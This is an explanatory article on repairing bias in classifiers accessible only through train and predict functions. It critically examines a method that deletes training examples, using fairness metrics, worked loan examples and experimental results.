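# Repairing bias in a classifier that exposes only its train and predict functions

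## What is a classifier that exposes only train and predict, and how is its bias measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into approvals and denials, and employers use them to screen job candidates. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from earlier cases. If the people who decided those cases treated some group unfairly, the rule tends to reproduce that unfairness. A classifier is biased if its decisions depend on a trait such as race or sex, or if they disadvantage one group more than another.

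An engineer who can change how a model learns has many ways to reduce its bias, but most other people have far less access. Some have a train function, which takes labelled data and returns a fitted model without showing how the fitting works. Some have only a predict function, which takes a case and returns the model's decision, sometimes with a score. Black-box repair means reducing a model's bias using only one or both of these functions. In *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, Verma, Ernst and Just (2021) describe a method that deletes suspect training examples and retrains the model. They say it needs only train and predict, and so conclude that "proprietary models can be debiased as long as their training data is accessible". How far that holds depends on what a person can see and do, and on what counts as bias.

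### The parts of a classifier

Suppose a bank wants to automate its loan approvals. It has a file of past applications, with one row per applicant. Each row contains features, such as income, savings, payment history, postcode and the amount requested, and a label, which is the answer the classifier should learn to give. The features and labels together make up the training data. Another column records a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which decisions should not depend. The features are usually written as X, the protected attribute as A, the label as Y and the classifier's decision as Ŷ.

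Some labels record a fact about the person being classified, while others record a decision someone made about that person. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan example in which the label records whether the borrower defaulted. In the example that Verma and colleagues use, the label records whether the bank granted the loan. A classifier trained on the bank's decisions learns to imitate loan officers, including their prejudices.

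Many classifiers compute a score, typically between 0 and 1, and approve every case above some threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of lenders who compare an applicant's FICO credit score with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful rejections.

In scikit-learn, a free Python machine-learning library, the train function is called "fit". A programmer creates an untrained classifier, then calls fit with the features and the labels. *API design for machine learning software* (2013) describes how every classification algorithm in the library offers this same call, so a program that uses only train and predict can swap one algorithm for another. Anyone can read scikit-learn's code, but a commercial service that trains models on its customers' uploads can offer the same two functions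 and hide everything else.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, labels only | Submit a case and see "approve" or "deny" | Outside auditor; customer of a closed product |
| Predict, with scores | Also see how far the case lies from the threshold | Customer of a prediction service; auditor with some cooperation from the vendor |
| Train and predict | Also fit new models on data of the holder's choosing | Customer of a training service |
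| Full internals | Read the model's parameters, compute its gradients, rewrite the learning algorithm | Vendor |

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Gradients measure how much the model's output or error would change if a parameter changed slightly.

Vendors have the access described in the table's last row and seldom share it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) notes that outside auditors rarely get a model's parameters or training data and usually have to submit cases and study the outputs. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) found that very few auditors of public-sector algorithms have seen a system's internals. Some auditors get less access than the table's first row describes. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's fraud detection algorithm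 for childcare allowances in 2021, it could not query the model and had only tables of right and wrong decisions for each gender. These tables still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes it as common for customers of an external prediction service to have no access to the training phase.

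Access to scores sometimes reduces the number of queries needed to measure bias. Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated an auditor who queries an income classifier one person at a time, until there is enough evidence to decide whether the gap in positive decisions between men and women exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. The true gap was 0.092. The audit took 2,349 queries on average with decisions alone, 2,157 with scores, and 708 with logits, the raw numbers that the classifier converts into scores between 0 and 1. On a second dataset, with a gap of 0.17, the averages were 191 for decisions, 94 for scores and 77 for logits. However, an auditor who uses scores or logits is testing whether their averages differ between the groups, which is only a proxy for the gap in decisions. For a measure that also takes true outcomes into account, scores and logits did not consistently reduce the number of queries.

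### What the box hides

People who write about access often use the terms black box, grey box and white box instead, but not consistently. Pitsiorlas and colleagues mention that access to logits is sometimes called "white-box", although it reveals no parameters. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reserve the term for full access to a model's parameters, activations (the values it computes along the way) and gradients, along with the ability to train it further.

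"Black box" is looser still, because it can refer to the finished model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the training data. Any of these can be hidden while the others are available. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) treat software as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and their tests would run with all three hidden. Agarwal and colleagues treat only the learning algorithm as a black box. They have the data and call the algorithm repeatedly. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) consider an inspector who sees the data that an employer's algorithm uses but never the algorithm. Casper and colleagues put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor can have a model's parameters without any of these.

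Verma and colleagues' claim applies only when the model and the algorithm are closed but the data is open. A vendor that keeps its model closed may well keep its data closed too, in which case the claim does not apply.

### Where a repair can go

Researchers sort repairs by when they intervene. According to *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020), pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the learning algorithm during training, and post-processing works on the finished model or its outputs.

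Repairs made before, during and after training each roughly call for one level of access, with exceptions. Changing the data takes the data and a train function. But reweighing, which gives training examples weights so that group and label become statistically independent, works only if the train function accepts weights, as Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) point out in *BiMi Sheets*. Many repairs during training require access to the full internals, but the method of Agarwal and colleagues does not. It calls the training algorithm from outside and steers it by changing the examples' weights between calls. Post-processing needs no retraining, which makes it the natural choice for the customer of a closed service. However, most post-processing methods for classifiers need scores, and Agarwal and colleagues add that these methods also need each new applicant's protected attribute at the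 moment of decision, which a lender may not have.

### Four measures of bias

Here are 100 invented loan decisions about two groups of 50 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Green | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups in the rate of positive decisions. Writing P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) for the probability that a blue applicant gets a loan:

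demographic parity difference = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green)| = |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.4

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates, with the less favoured group on top:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33

A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean parity. Otherwise, a disparity can look large by one measure and small by the other. A lender that approves 3% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.33, but a difference of only 0.02.

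The ratio is popular because of American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If blue approvals stayed at 30, the bank would need 24 green approvals to reach 80%, and it has 10. However, a rate below the threshold is only evidence. The regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), lets agencies look at a longer period or at similar cases elsewhere when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Feldman and colleagues, who adopt 0.8 as their threshold, note that the Supreme Court has resisted any rigid formula and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity.

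Both of these measures ignore whether the decisions were right. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, takes that into account. It requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = blue, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = y) for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier approves. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier approves. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

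If a classifier reproduces all 100 decisions in the table and those decisions are used as the labels, its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, but its demographic parity difference is still 0.4. Hardt and colleagues consider it a strength of equalized odds that a perfect predictor always passes, which is reasonable when the label records repayment. But when the label records a loan officer's decision, a classifier that perfectly copies a prejudiced officer also passes. A classifier can also come close to demographic parity while violating equalized odds. One that Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained for demographic parity had a parity difference of 0.004 and a gap in true positive rates of 0.32.

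Individual discrimination drops the comparison of groups and looks at pairs of similar people:

individual discrimination = (similar pairs that get different decisions) / (all similar pairs)

If a bank submits 1,000 such pairs to its classifier and the two decisions differ in 150 of them, individual discrimination is 15%. The idea goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which asked that similar individuals get similar treatment, with similarity defined by a measure designed for each task. Such a measure is hard to design. In practice, according to *FairRF* (2026), researchers mostly count two people as similar if they differ only in sensitive attributes.

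Galhotra and colleagues show why a group measure cannot replace this one. In their example, loan software approves a random 30% of applicants in one racial group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. The approval rates are equal, so the demographic parity difference is 0, but changing only an applicant's race can change the decision.

The measures also differ in what they require. A table of past decisions with a group column is enough to calculate the demographic parity difference and the ratio. Equalized odds also requires labels, but a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Individual discrimination, as researchers usually estimate it, requires a predict function that accepts made-up applicants, since a bank's files will contain few pairs of people who match in everything except race.

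### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the race column and retraining often fails to repair the bias, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data contain nothing about skin colour. Its system learns that people in one postcode tend to default on loans. If postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans to everyone who lives there harms people of that origin.

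Suppose the bank deletes the group column and the new classifier still approves 30 of the 50 blue applicants and 10 of the 50 green ones. Anyone can then guess an applicant's group from the decision, blue if approved and green if denied. The guess is wrong for 20 blue applicants and 10 green ones, so the error rates are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Tossing a coin would give an average of 0.5. Since the classifier used only the remaining features, those features must carry information about the group. Feldman and colleagues show that, in general, this average error equals (1 − demographic parity difference) / 2.

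They also reverse the argument to get a test. If no algorithm can predict the group from the other features with an average error of 0.475 or less, then no classifier that uses those features and approves 20% of green applicants can fall to or below the four-fifths line. The inspector needs the data to run this test but doesn't need to look inside the classifier.

If the race column is deleted, the classifier must return the same decision for two applicants who differ only in race. Under the usual definition of similarity, its individual discrimination is then zero by construction, even though the gap between the groups may not have changed. A report of 0% individual discrimination therefore means little unless the reader knows which features the classifier received and how its makers defined a similar pair.

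*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) gives some direct evidence that disparities remain after the protected attribute is deleted. It reports a test on American consumer loans from 2007 to 2018, using income group as the protected attribute because the public data included neither race nor gender. With income removed, a simple statistical classifier still caught 62.8% of defaults among middle-income borrowers and 57.7% among high-income ones. Interest rate and loan size were among the proxies for income. The gap is modest and may not hold for race or for mortgages.

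Proxies can work singly or in combination, which makes them hard to list by hand. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure their joint strength by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and recording how well it separates the groups. This overall figure can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, written at the lending company Upstart, describes a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. The feature reveals little on average, but anyone marked "yes" must belong to the group, and a flexible enough model can treat those people differently on that basis. Sharma therefore tests for the single value, or range of values, of a feature at which the share of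 group members is highest.

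## How does deleting training examples reduce discrimination?

Verma and colleagues remove rows from the training data, rather than the column that holds the protected attribute. They conjecture that some past decisions are more biased than the rest and have more effect on what a model learns, so a model retrained without those decisions should discriminate less. They expect most rows to be worth keeping, reasoning that a bank whose decisions were mostly unsound would have lost out to its rivals.

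Prejudiced training examples are hard to find because nothing in a loan file marks a decision as prejudiced. Verma and colleagues consider a manual check too expensive and open to the same prejudices as the original decisions, so their method starts from the trained model. It finds pairs of similar people who get different decisions, then traces those decisions back to the training examples behind them.

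### Testing with generated pairs

The pair test comes from Themis, a testing tool that Galhotra and colleagues released in 2017. Themis needs a predict function and a list of the features with their allowed values. It generates a random person by picking each value uniformly, changes the protected attribute, and submits both versions to the predict function. If the two decisions differ, the protected attribute alone caused the difference. The test is easy to automate because it doesn't require knowing the right decision.

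Testing every possible applicant would take too long, so Themis keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough:

margin of error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here p is the share of people tested so far whose decision changed, r is the number tested, and z depends on how confident the tester wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). If 26% of 700 pairs get different decisions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 700) = 0.032, so the true share is probably between 23% and 29%.

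Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 versions of software that makes financial decisions. Twelve came from research on avoiding discrimination, but some of those still discriminated, in the worst case against 98% of one subset of possible applicants. Themis only measures discrimination. Verma and colleagues, who credit it as their inspiration, used the pair test as the first stage of a repair method.

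### From unfair decisions to training examples

The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Generate pairs of similar people, 100 times as many pairs as there are training examples. In the simplest version, the two people match in everything except the protected attribute.
3. Submit both people to the model and keep the pairs that get different decisions.
4. From each of these pairs, pick the person whose decision the model is less confident about. Assume that this is the one whom the model treated unfairly.
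5. Rank the training examples by how much they contributed, on average, to the unfair decisions.
6. Delete the top 1%, retrain, and measure individual discrimination again. Continue, 1% at a time, until it stops falling, then go back one step.

Suppose the model gives a white applicant a 95% probability of approval and an otherwise identical black applicant a 60% probability of denial. Step 4 picks the black applicant. If the model had been 90% sure of the denial and 55% sure of the approval, step 4 would have picked the white applicant, on the assumption that the loan was undeserved. Verma and colleagues present this rule as a heuristic. It can go wrong when a model has learned a prejudice thoroughly, because the model will then deny black applicants with high confidence.

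Step 5 uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model each time. The estimate relies on the model's gradients, which train and predict functions do not return. Step 4 also needs scores, and the whole procedure needs the protected attribute. The published method therefore needs more than the two functions named in the paper. The researchers could easily meet these requirements because they built all the models in their experiments themselves.

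The method deletes suspect examples rather than correcting their labels, because a wrong label is only one possible cause of discrimination. The bank's sample may also be skewed, so that most of the recorded applicants from one group happen to be people it rejected. Changing those applicants' labels would be a mistake, because the bank may have been right to reject each of them. After deleting the rows, the bank can also drop the protected attribute before training its final model.

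### Seven loans

Verma and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented file of seven loan decisions, in which income and wealth run from 0 to 1.

| Loan | Income | Wealth | Race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | White | Approved |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Black | Denied |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | White | Approved |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Black | Denied |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | White | Denied |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Black | Denied |
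| 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Black | Approved |

Loan 2 is the biased decision, because the bank approved every white applicant with a high income but turned down this black applicant, who earned more than one of them. A model trained on the seven loans treated the two members of a pair differently in 181 of 700 generated pairs, or 26%. The influence ranking of the loans, from most to least responsible, was 2, 7, 3, 1, 4, 6, 5.

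Deleting loan 2 and retraining left only 1 of the 700 pairs (0.14%) with different decisions. Deleting loan 7 as well raised that share to 16%, so the method stops after loan 2.

The second deletion did harm because loan 7 is the file's only approval of a black applicant. Without loans 2 and 7, the bank has rejected every black applicant in the file and approved two of the three white ones, so a model can again use race to predict the decision. A high place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence of prejudice. The check after retraining saved loan 7. With a larger file, each step deletes many examples at once, and the method accepts the whole batch if discrimination falls overall, so it could delete several loans like loan 7 without anyone noticing.

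### The experiments

Verma and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks drawn from six real datasets. Two tasks predict income from census data, one with sex as the protected attribute and the other with race. Two use data on criminal defendants, one with actual reoffending as the label and the other with a prediction of it. The remaining four concern German credit applicants, students' exam results, credit card defaults, and salaries. The datasets range from 52 people to about 45,000.

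Every model was a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each task had 240 training settings, which combined three sizes for the first layer, two for the second, two batch sizes and 20 random orderings of the data. The models were trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

They describe the method as outperforming seven previous approaches, but one of the seven is no repair at all. Another is dropping the protected attribute. Disparate impact removal, which comes from Feldman and colleagues, shifts feature values until the groups look alike. Preferential sampling repeats some examples and leaves out others, while massaging changes some labels. Learned fair representations re-encode each person in a way that hides the group. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess the group. These are the averages over the eight tasks, in per cent:

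| Repair | Individual discrimination | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 81 | 21 |
| Dropping the attribute | 0 | 85 | 13 |
| Disparate impact removal | 4.2 | 76 | 22 |
| Preferential sampling | 0.15 | 77 | 11 |
| Massaging | 4.6 | 82 | 11 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.018 | 72 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 7.5 | 81 | 6.6 |
| Deleting examples | 0 | 87 | 13 |

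Deleting examples eliminated individual discrimination, raised accuracy by six points and cut the gap between groups from 21% to 13%. These are best-case figures because, for each task and repair, they come from whichever of the 240 models had the least individual discrimination, with ties going to the most accurate.

Dropping the attribute, a much simpler repair, did almost as well as deleting examples. On the averages in Verma and colleagues' tables, it improved accuracy, the gap between groups, and individual discrimination, although they conclude that only their own technique improved all three. Its score of 0% on individual discrimination holds by construction, as they acknowledge. Deleting examples gave an average accuracy two points higher than dropping the attribute did, with the same average gap between groups.

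In a second set of experiments, similar people could also differ by up to 10% on each numerical feature, so dropping the attribute no longer guaranteed a score of zero. Individual discrimination averaged 5.6% with no repair, 1.2% after dropping the attribute and 0.65% after deleting examples. Only learned fair representations did better, at 0.24%, but their accuracy was 75%, compared with 91% for deletion. Deletion did better than dropping the attribute on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were the two census tasks, which have the most data.

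The looser definition of similarity also changes what the score means, because any lender with a cut-off will approve someone just above it and reject someone just below, whatever their race. When a model doesn't receive the protected attribute, a pair can get different decisions only if their other attributes put them on opposite sides of a cut-off. The improvement from 1.2% to 0.65% therefore can't come from relying less directly on race or sex. It probably means that fewer of the generated people fell close to a cut-off. A model that approved everyone would score 0%, because no pair would get different decisions.

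### The gap between groups

Verma and colleagues' method reduced the gap between groups on average, but not in every case, although they write that it always does. In the results summarised in the table, the gap grew on three of the eight tasks, from 1.6% to 9.8% for German credit, from 15% to 25% for exam results, and from 21% to 25% for actual reoffending. In the experiments with slightly different people, it grew on two tasks, from 1.6% to 7.6% for German credit and from 0% to 30% for salaries. The salary result means little because the test set was a fifth of 52 people, or about ten.

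When the most accurate of the 240 models was picked for each task, instead of the least discriminating, the gap shrank on all eight tasks under both definitions of similarity. A bank that picks the model with the least individual discrimination, as the method intends, runs a greater risk of widening the gap.

As with dropping the attribute, reducing individual discrimination to 0% does not rule out a gap between groups. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap never exceeds individual discrimination when both are measured across all possible inputs. Every combination of income, savings and postcode is then equally common in both groups, so if changing a person's race never changes the decision, the groups must have the same approval rate. Among real applicants, some combinations are more common in one group than in the other. Deleting rows, like deleting a column, leaves these proxies in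 the data, so approval rates can still differ.

### The cleaned test set

The accuracy figures need more caution than the discrimination figures. For each task, Verma and colleagues collected every example that any of the 240 runs had deleted, called these examples unfair, and removed them from the test sets too. They measured the accuracy of all eight approaches on the remaining test examples.

They did this because, if past decisions were prejudiced, a model that copies the prejudice will score well on them and a fairer model will seem less accurate. They want a model that does well on fair decisions, and they believe their method can tell which decisions those are. They took the argument from *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019), which criticises researchers for assuming biased labels when they design a repair and then forgetting the bias when they evaluate it.

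Wick and colleagues tested their argument on data for which they knew the unbiased labels. They generated some of the data and took the rest from the records of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They treated the recorded outcomes as unbiased, then corrupted some of them to the disadvantage of one group. After training several classifiers on the corrupted labels, they found that the fairer ones often looked less accurate when scored against those labels but were more accurate when scored against the original ones.

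This reversal depends on the assumption that the groups do not really differ in the quality being predicted. Wick and colleagues built that assumption into their generated data and selected COMPAS records to make it true there too. When they used COMPAS records without that selection, enforcing equal rates at first reduced accuracy even against the original labels, and improved it only after they had corrupted enough labels. According to the meta-review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, reviewers liked the paper's ideas but were dissatisfied with its experiments.

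Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023) take the same position in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*. They propose that researchers train on data that may contain discrimination and test on data that does not. To make this possible, they add discrimination to the training data themselves, so they know what the fair decisions would have been.

Verma and colleagues had no such record of the fair decisions. Their own deletion method determined which labels counted as fair, which gives it an advantage over its competitors. It removes certain kinds of examples from its training data, and the same kinds are missing from the test data. The other approaches train on data that still contains them. Verma and colleagues point out that no model influences the choice of its own test examples, because each example is selected only by runs that had it in their training data. This rules out a direct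 leak, but all the runs selected examples by the same criterion.

The reoffending results suggest that the effect is large. The most accurate model with deletion predicted actual reoffending with 100% accuracy, compared with 77% for the most accurate model with no repair. The data contain only ten features per defendant, which are unlikely to determine whether someone will reoffend. More likely, the cleaning removed most of the defendants who did not fit the pattern. The label in this task was also meant to record what defendants did, so there was no prejudiced decision to delete. The label may still be biased because, as Wick and colleagues note, it covers only two years and misses undetected crimes.

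The tables don't include accuracy on the original test sets, so we can't tell how much of the six-point gain comes from the cleaning. Accuracy fell slightly in a similar experiment in *DIVINE* (2021), which used influence functions to find the COMPAS examples that contributed most to unfairness. Deleting 10% of the training data reduced the paper's measure of unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. *DIVINE* measured both on the training data, so the result may not carry over to new defendants.

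None of this affects the scores for individual discrimination, which come from generated pairs and involve no labels.

### People who could not exist

Those scores have a different weakness because the method, like Themis, picks a generated person's features at random from the allowed values, even if the combination doesn't occur in real life. For example, the salary data include age, academic rank and years of experience, so the method can generate a 30-year-old full professor with 25 years' experience.

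Changing the protected attribute can make the generated people less realistic. Verma and colleagues mention that their generator could produce a man who graduated from a women's college. They know of one such man, but a dataset with many of them may reveal little about discrimination against the college's graduates. Their other example is a basketball coach suspected of ethnic bias. Bolivian men average 160 cm in height and Bosnian men 184 cm, so changing a player's ethnicity but not his height produces people who rarely try out. Finding similar pairs among real people instead requires a very large sample. Verma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

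Galhotra and colleagues argue for using the full range of inputs, because restricting a test to realistic ones can hide discrimination that the software is capable of. But they accept that a bank may care only about people like its own customers, so Themis can also take a description of those customers and measure what the researchers call apparent discrimination. Themis gives no margin of error for this measurement, because the result is only as accurate as the description.

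Generated people who don't resemble real ones do more harm in a repair than in a measurement, because they determine which real examples the method deletes. With 20 or more features, real applicants have only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so some deletions may correct decisions about people who will never apply. A classifier could also score 0% for discrimination on the three million pairs that Verma and colleagues generated for the credit default data, yet still discriminate within the few combinations that real customers have.

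The pair test can also miss discrimination because it changes too little. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, also called *Fairness Testing*, that the test ignores any relationship between the protected attribute and the other features. A stricter test, based on counterfactual fairness, also changes everything that depends on the protected attribute. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this when they generate pairs in *Fairness Invariants*, so changing a person's sex from male to female also changes "husband" to "wife".

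In one example from Akash and colleagues, a simple hiring program considers only the rank of an applicant's college and years of experience. It never receives ethnicity, so the result of the ordinary pair test would be 0%. But in the simulated population, members of one ethnic group attend colleges that rank five places lower. When Akash and colleagues changed applicants' ethnicity and adjusted college rank to match, 2,250 of 30,000 applicants (7.5%) got a different decision. This test requires knowing which features depend on ethnicity and by how much.

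### Later work on deletion

No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments or compared the method directly with later deletion methods, though other researchers have tested some of the ideas behind the paper. Verma and colleagues list it as a preprint from February 2021.

One hypothesis is that influence functions rank the most biased examples first. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) checked whether influence scores can find wrong labels that they had planted. They took about 11,800 images of handwritten 4s and 9s, relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, and trained a small network on the result. They scored each training image by how much it contributed to the network's mistakes on test images. A cut-off that flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (about 1,070) flagged only 0.4% of the right ones (about 40). They repeated the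 experiment with chest X-rays, relabelling 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs. The wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but the signal was weaker.

This supports the ranking step, but under easier conditions than a bank would face. Jørgensen and colleagues knew which of the network's decisions were mistakes because the test images had correct labels, while Verma and colleagues have to guess from the model's confidence. The planted errors also stood out because correctly labelled 9s outnumbered them. If a bank had denied most of its well-qualified black applicants, the few approvals would stand out instead.

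MIT's *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* describes a later method that deletes the training examples most responsible for a model's errors on minority groups. It deletes far fewer examples than the usual practice of balancing the groups, so it preserves overall accuracy. It targets error rates, so it wouldn't necessarily change how a model treats pairs.

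Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, avoid generated people altogether. They compare each person in the training data with real, similar people from the other group:

bias score = (weight of similar people in the other group with the opposite label) / (weight of all similar people in the other group)

People get more weight if they are more similar and if their labels are more credible. A label is credible if similar people in the same group have the same label. Weighting by credibility keeps a single unusual decision from distorting the scores. The calculation uses only the data, so it doesn't require a trained model or its gradients. Liu and colleagues then delete a small share of the examples with the highest scores. They report that this reduces both individual and group unfairness with little or no loss of accuracy.

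The seven loans show how this differs from an influence ranking. Two applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.25. Loan 2, the biased denial, has two similar white applicants, loans 1 and 3. The bank approved both, so loan 2 gets the maximum score of 1. Loan 7 has the same two neighbours but was also approved, so it scores 0 and is not deleted, whereas the influence functions ranked it second. Loan 6, a denial to a black applicant with an income of 0.5, gets no score because the file contains no white applicant with a similar income.

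## Can the harmful examples be found without seeing inside the model?

Ranking the training examples is the only step of Verma and colleagues' method that requires seeing inside the model. If a bank could rank the examples some other way, it could use the method on any closed model that returns scores.

Most of the alternatives replace the influence calculation with retraining, which works on any model but gives noisy estimates. Others do the calculation on a different, open model, and the resulting ranking may not hold for the closed one.

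### The influence formula

Influence functions date from the statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. For a test case t and a training example z, the formula is:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

change in error on t after deleting z ≈ −influence(z, t) / n

Here n is the number of training examples, θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

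- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z. It measures how hard z pulls on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well pulls only weakly.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a movement of the parameters.
- ∇L(t, θ̂) turns that movement into a change in the error on t.

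For example, a model might have a single parameter, the approval probability it predicts for everyone. It learns from ten loans, six approved (1) and four denied (0), and its loss is half the squared error. The best value is the average, 0.6. The gradient is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for a denied loan and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for a test applicant who should be approved, and H is 1. The formula predicts that deleting one denial will change the applicant's loss by 0.6 × (−0.4) / 10 = −0.024. Retraining on the other nine loans moves the parameter to 0.667 and the applicant's loss from 0.08 to 0.0556, a change of −0.0244.

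The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest loss, and that the loss is a smooth function with a single minimum. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, but the estimates can still be useful. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of deleting examples from a set of handwritten digits. The two matched closely for a simple statistical classifier, and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that hadn't finished training.

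In another test, they predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who hadn't, and the model then misclassified many other children. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Reading the model's parameters did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child.

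The formula is less reliable for large deletions because it assumes the model changes only slightly. Koh and Liang leave open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation. Verma and colleagues delete about 360 examples at a time from their largest dataset, which makes the approximation less reliable, but they retrain and check after each step.

Koh and Liang call models black boxes because their predictions are hard to explain, not because access to them is restricted. Their method needs gradients and Hessian-vector products, so it doesn't work on a model that exposes only its train and predict functions.

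### Retraining without one example

The simplest alternative is leave-one-out retraining. The bank deletes one example, retrains, and compares the two models:

effect of example i = V(D) − V(D without i)

D is the training data, and V(D) is any score of a model trained on it, such as its individual discrimination. This works with any train function. The bank can measure each new model's discrimination directly, so it doesn't need the method's guess about which member of a pair the model treated unfairly. A predict function that returns only decisions is therefore enough.

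The Adult census data, which Verma and colleagues used for two of their tasks, contain 45,222 people. Retraining without each person in turn takes 45,222 retrainings, or about 36,200 if the bank sets aside a fifth of the data for testing. Small networks train quickly, though Koh and Liang describe this approach as prohibitively slow. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026), Kim, Mitchell and Wang needed about a second to retrain a network on the Adult data, so 45,222 retrainings would take about twelve and a half hours. They also tried four implementations of influence functions on a small dataset of students' exam results, and these took between 1 and 70 hours per test case. A program could retrain without each student in turn in a few minutes. Other implementations of influence functions are much faster, so retraining may not be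 faster in general.

### Noise between training runs

Randomness in training is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. Training a neural network starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Deleting one example may change the model less than retraining on the same data does.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured a related kind of variation. They drew 101 random resamples of the same training data, trained a model on each, and checked how often the models agreed about each person in the test data:

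self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₁ predict "yes" and B₀ predict "no". The result is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. On the COMPAS records, using random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote), about half of the defendants scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which model was used. Predictions on the Adult data were steadier, with most people scoring above 0.9, though they were more arbitrary for men than for women.

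Resampling changes the data much more than deleting one example does, so these figures overstate the noise in a leave-one-out test. They still show that many decisions can flip even when nobody has removed a biased example, so an apparent improvement after a deletion may be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues also found that, once they accounted for this variation, most of the standard fairness datasets looked close to fair before any repair.

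Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise. If a bank trains k models with an example and k without it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s × √(2 / k)

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose individual discrimination varies by one percentage point between runs. If deleting a block of examples lowers it by one point, eight runs with the block and eight without bring the standard error down to half a point, which is enough to make the effect visible. If deleting a single example lowers it by 0.01 points, the same precision relative to the effect takes 80,000 runs each way.

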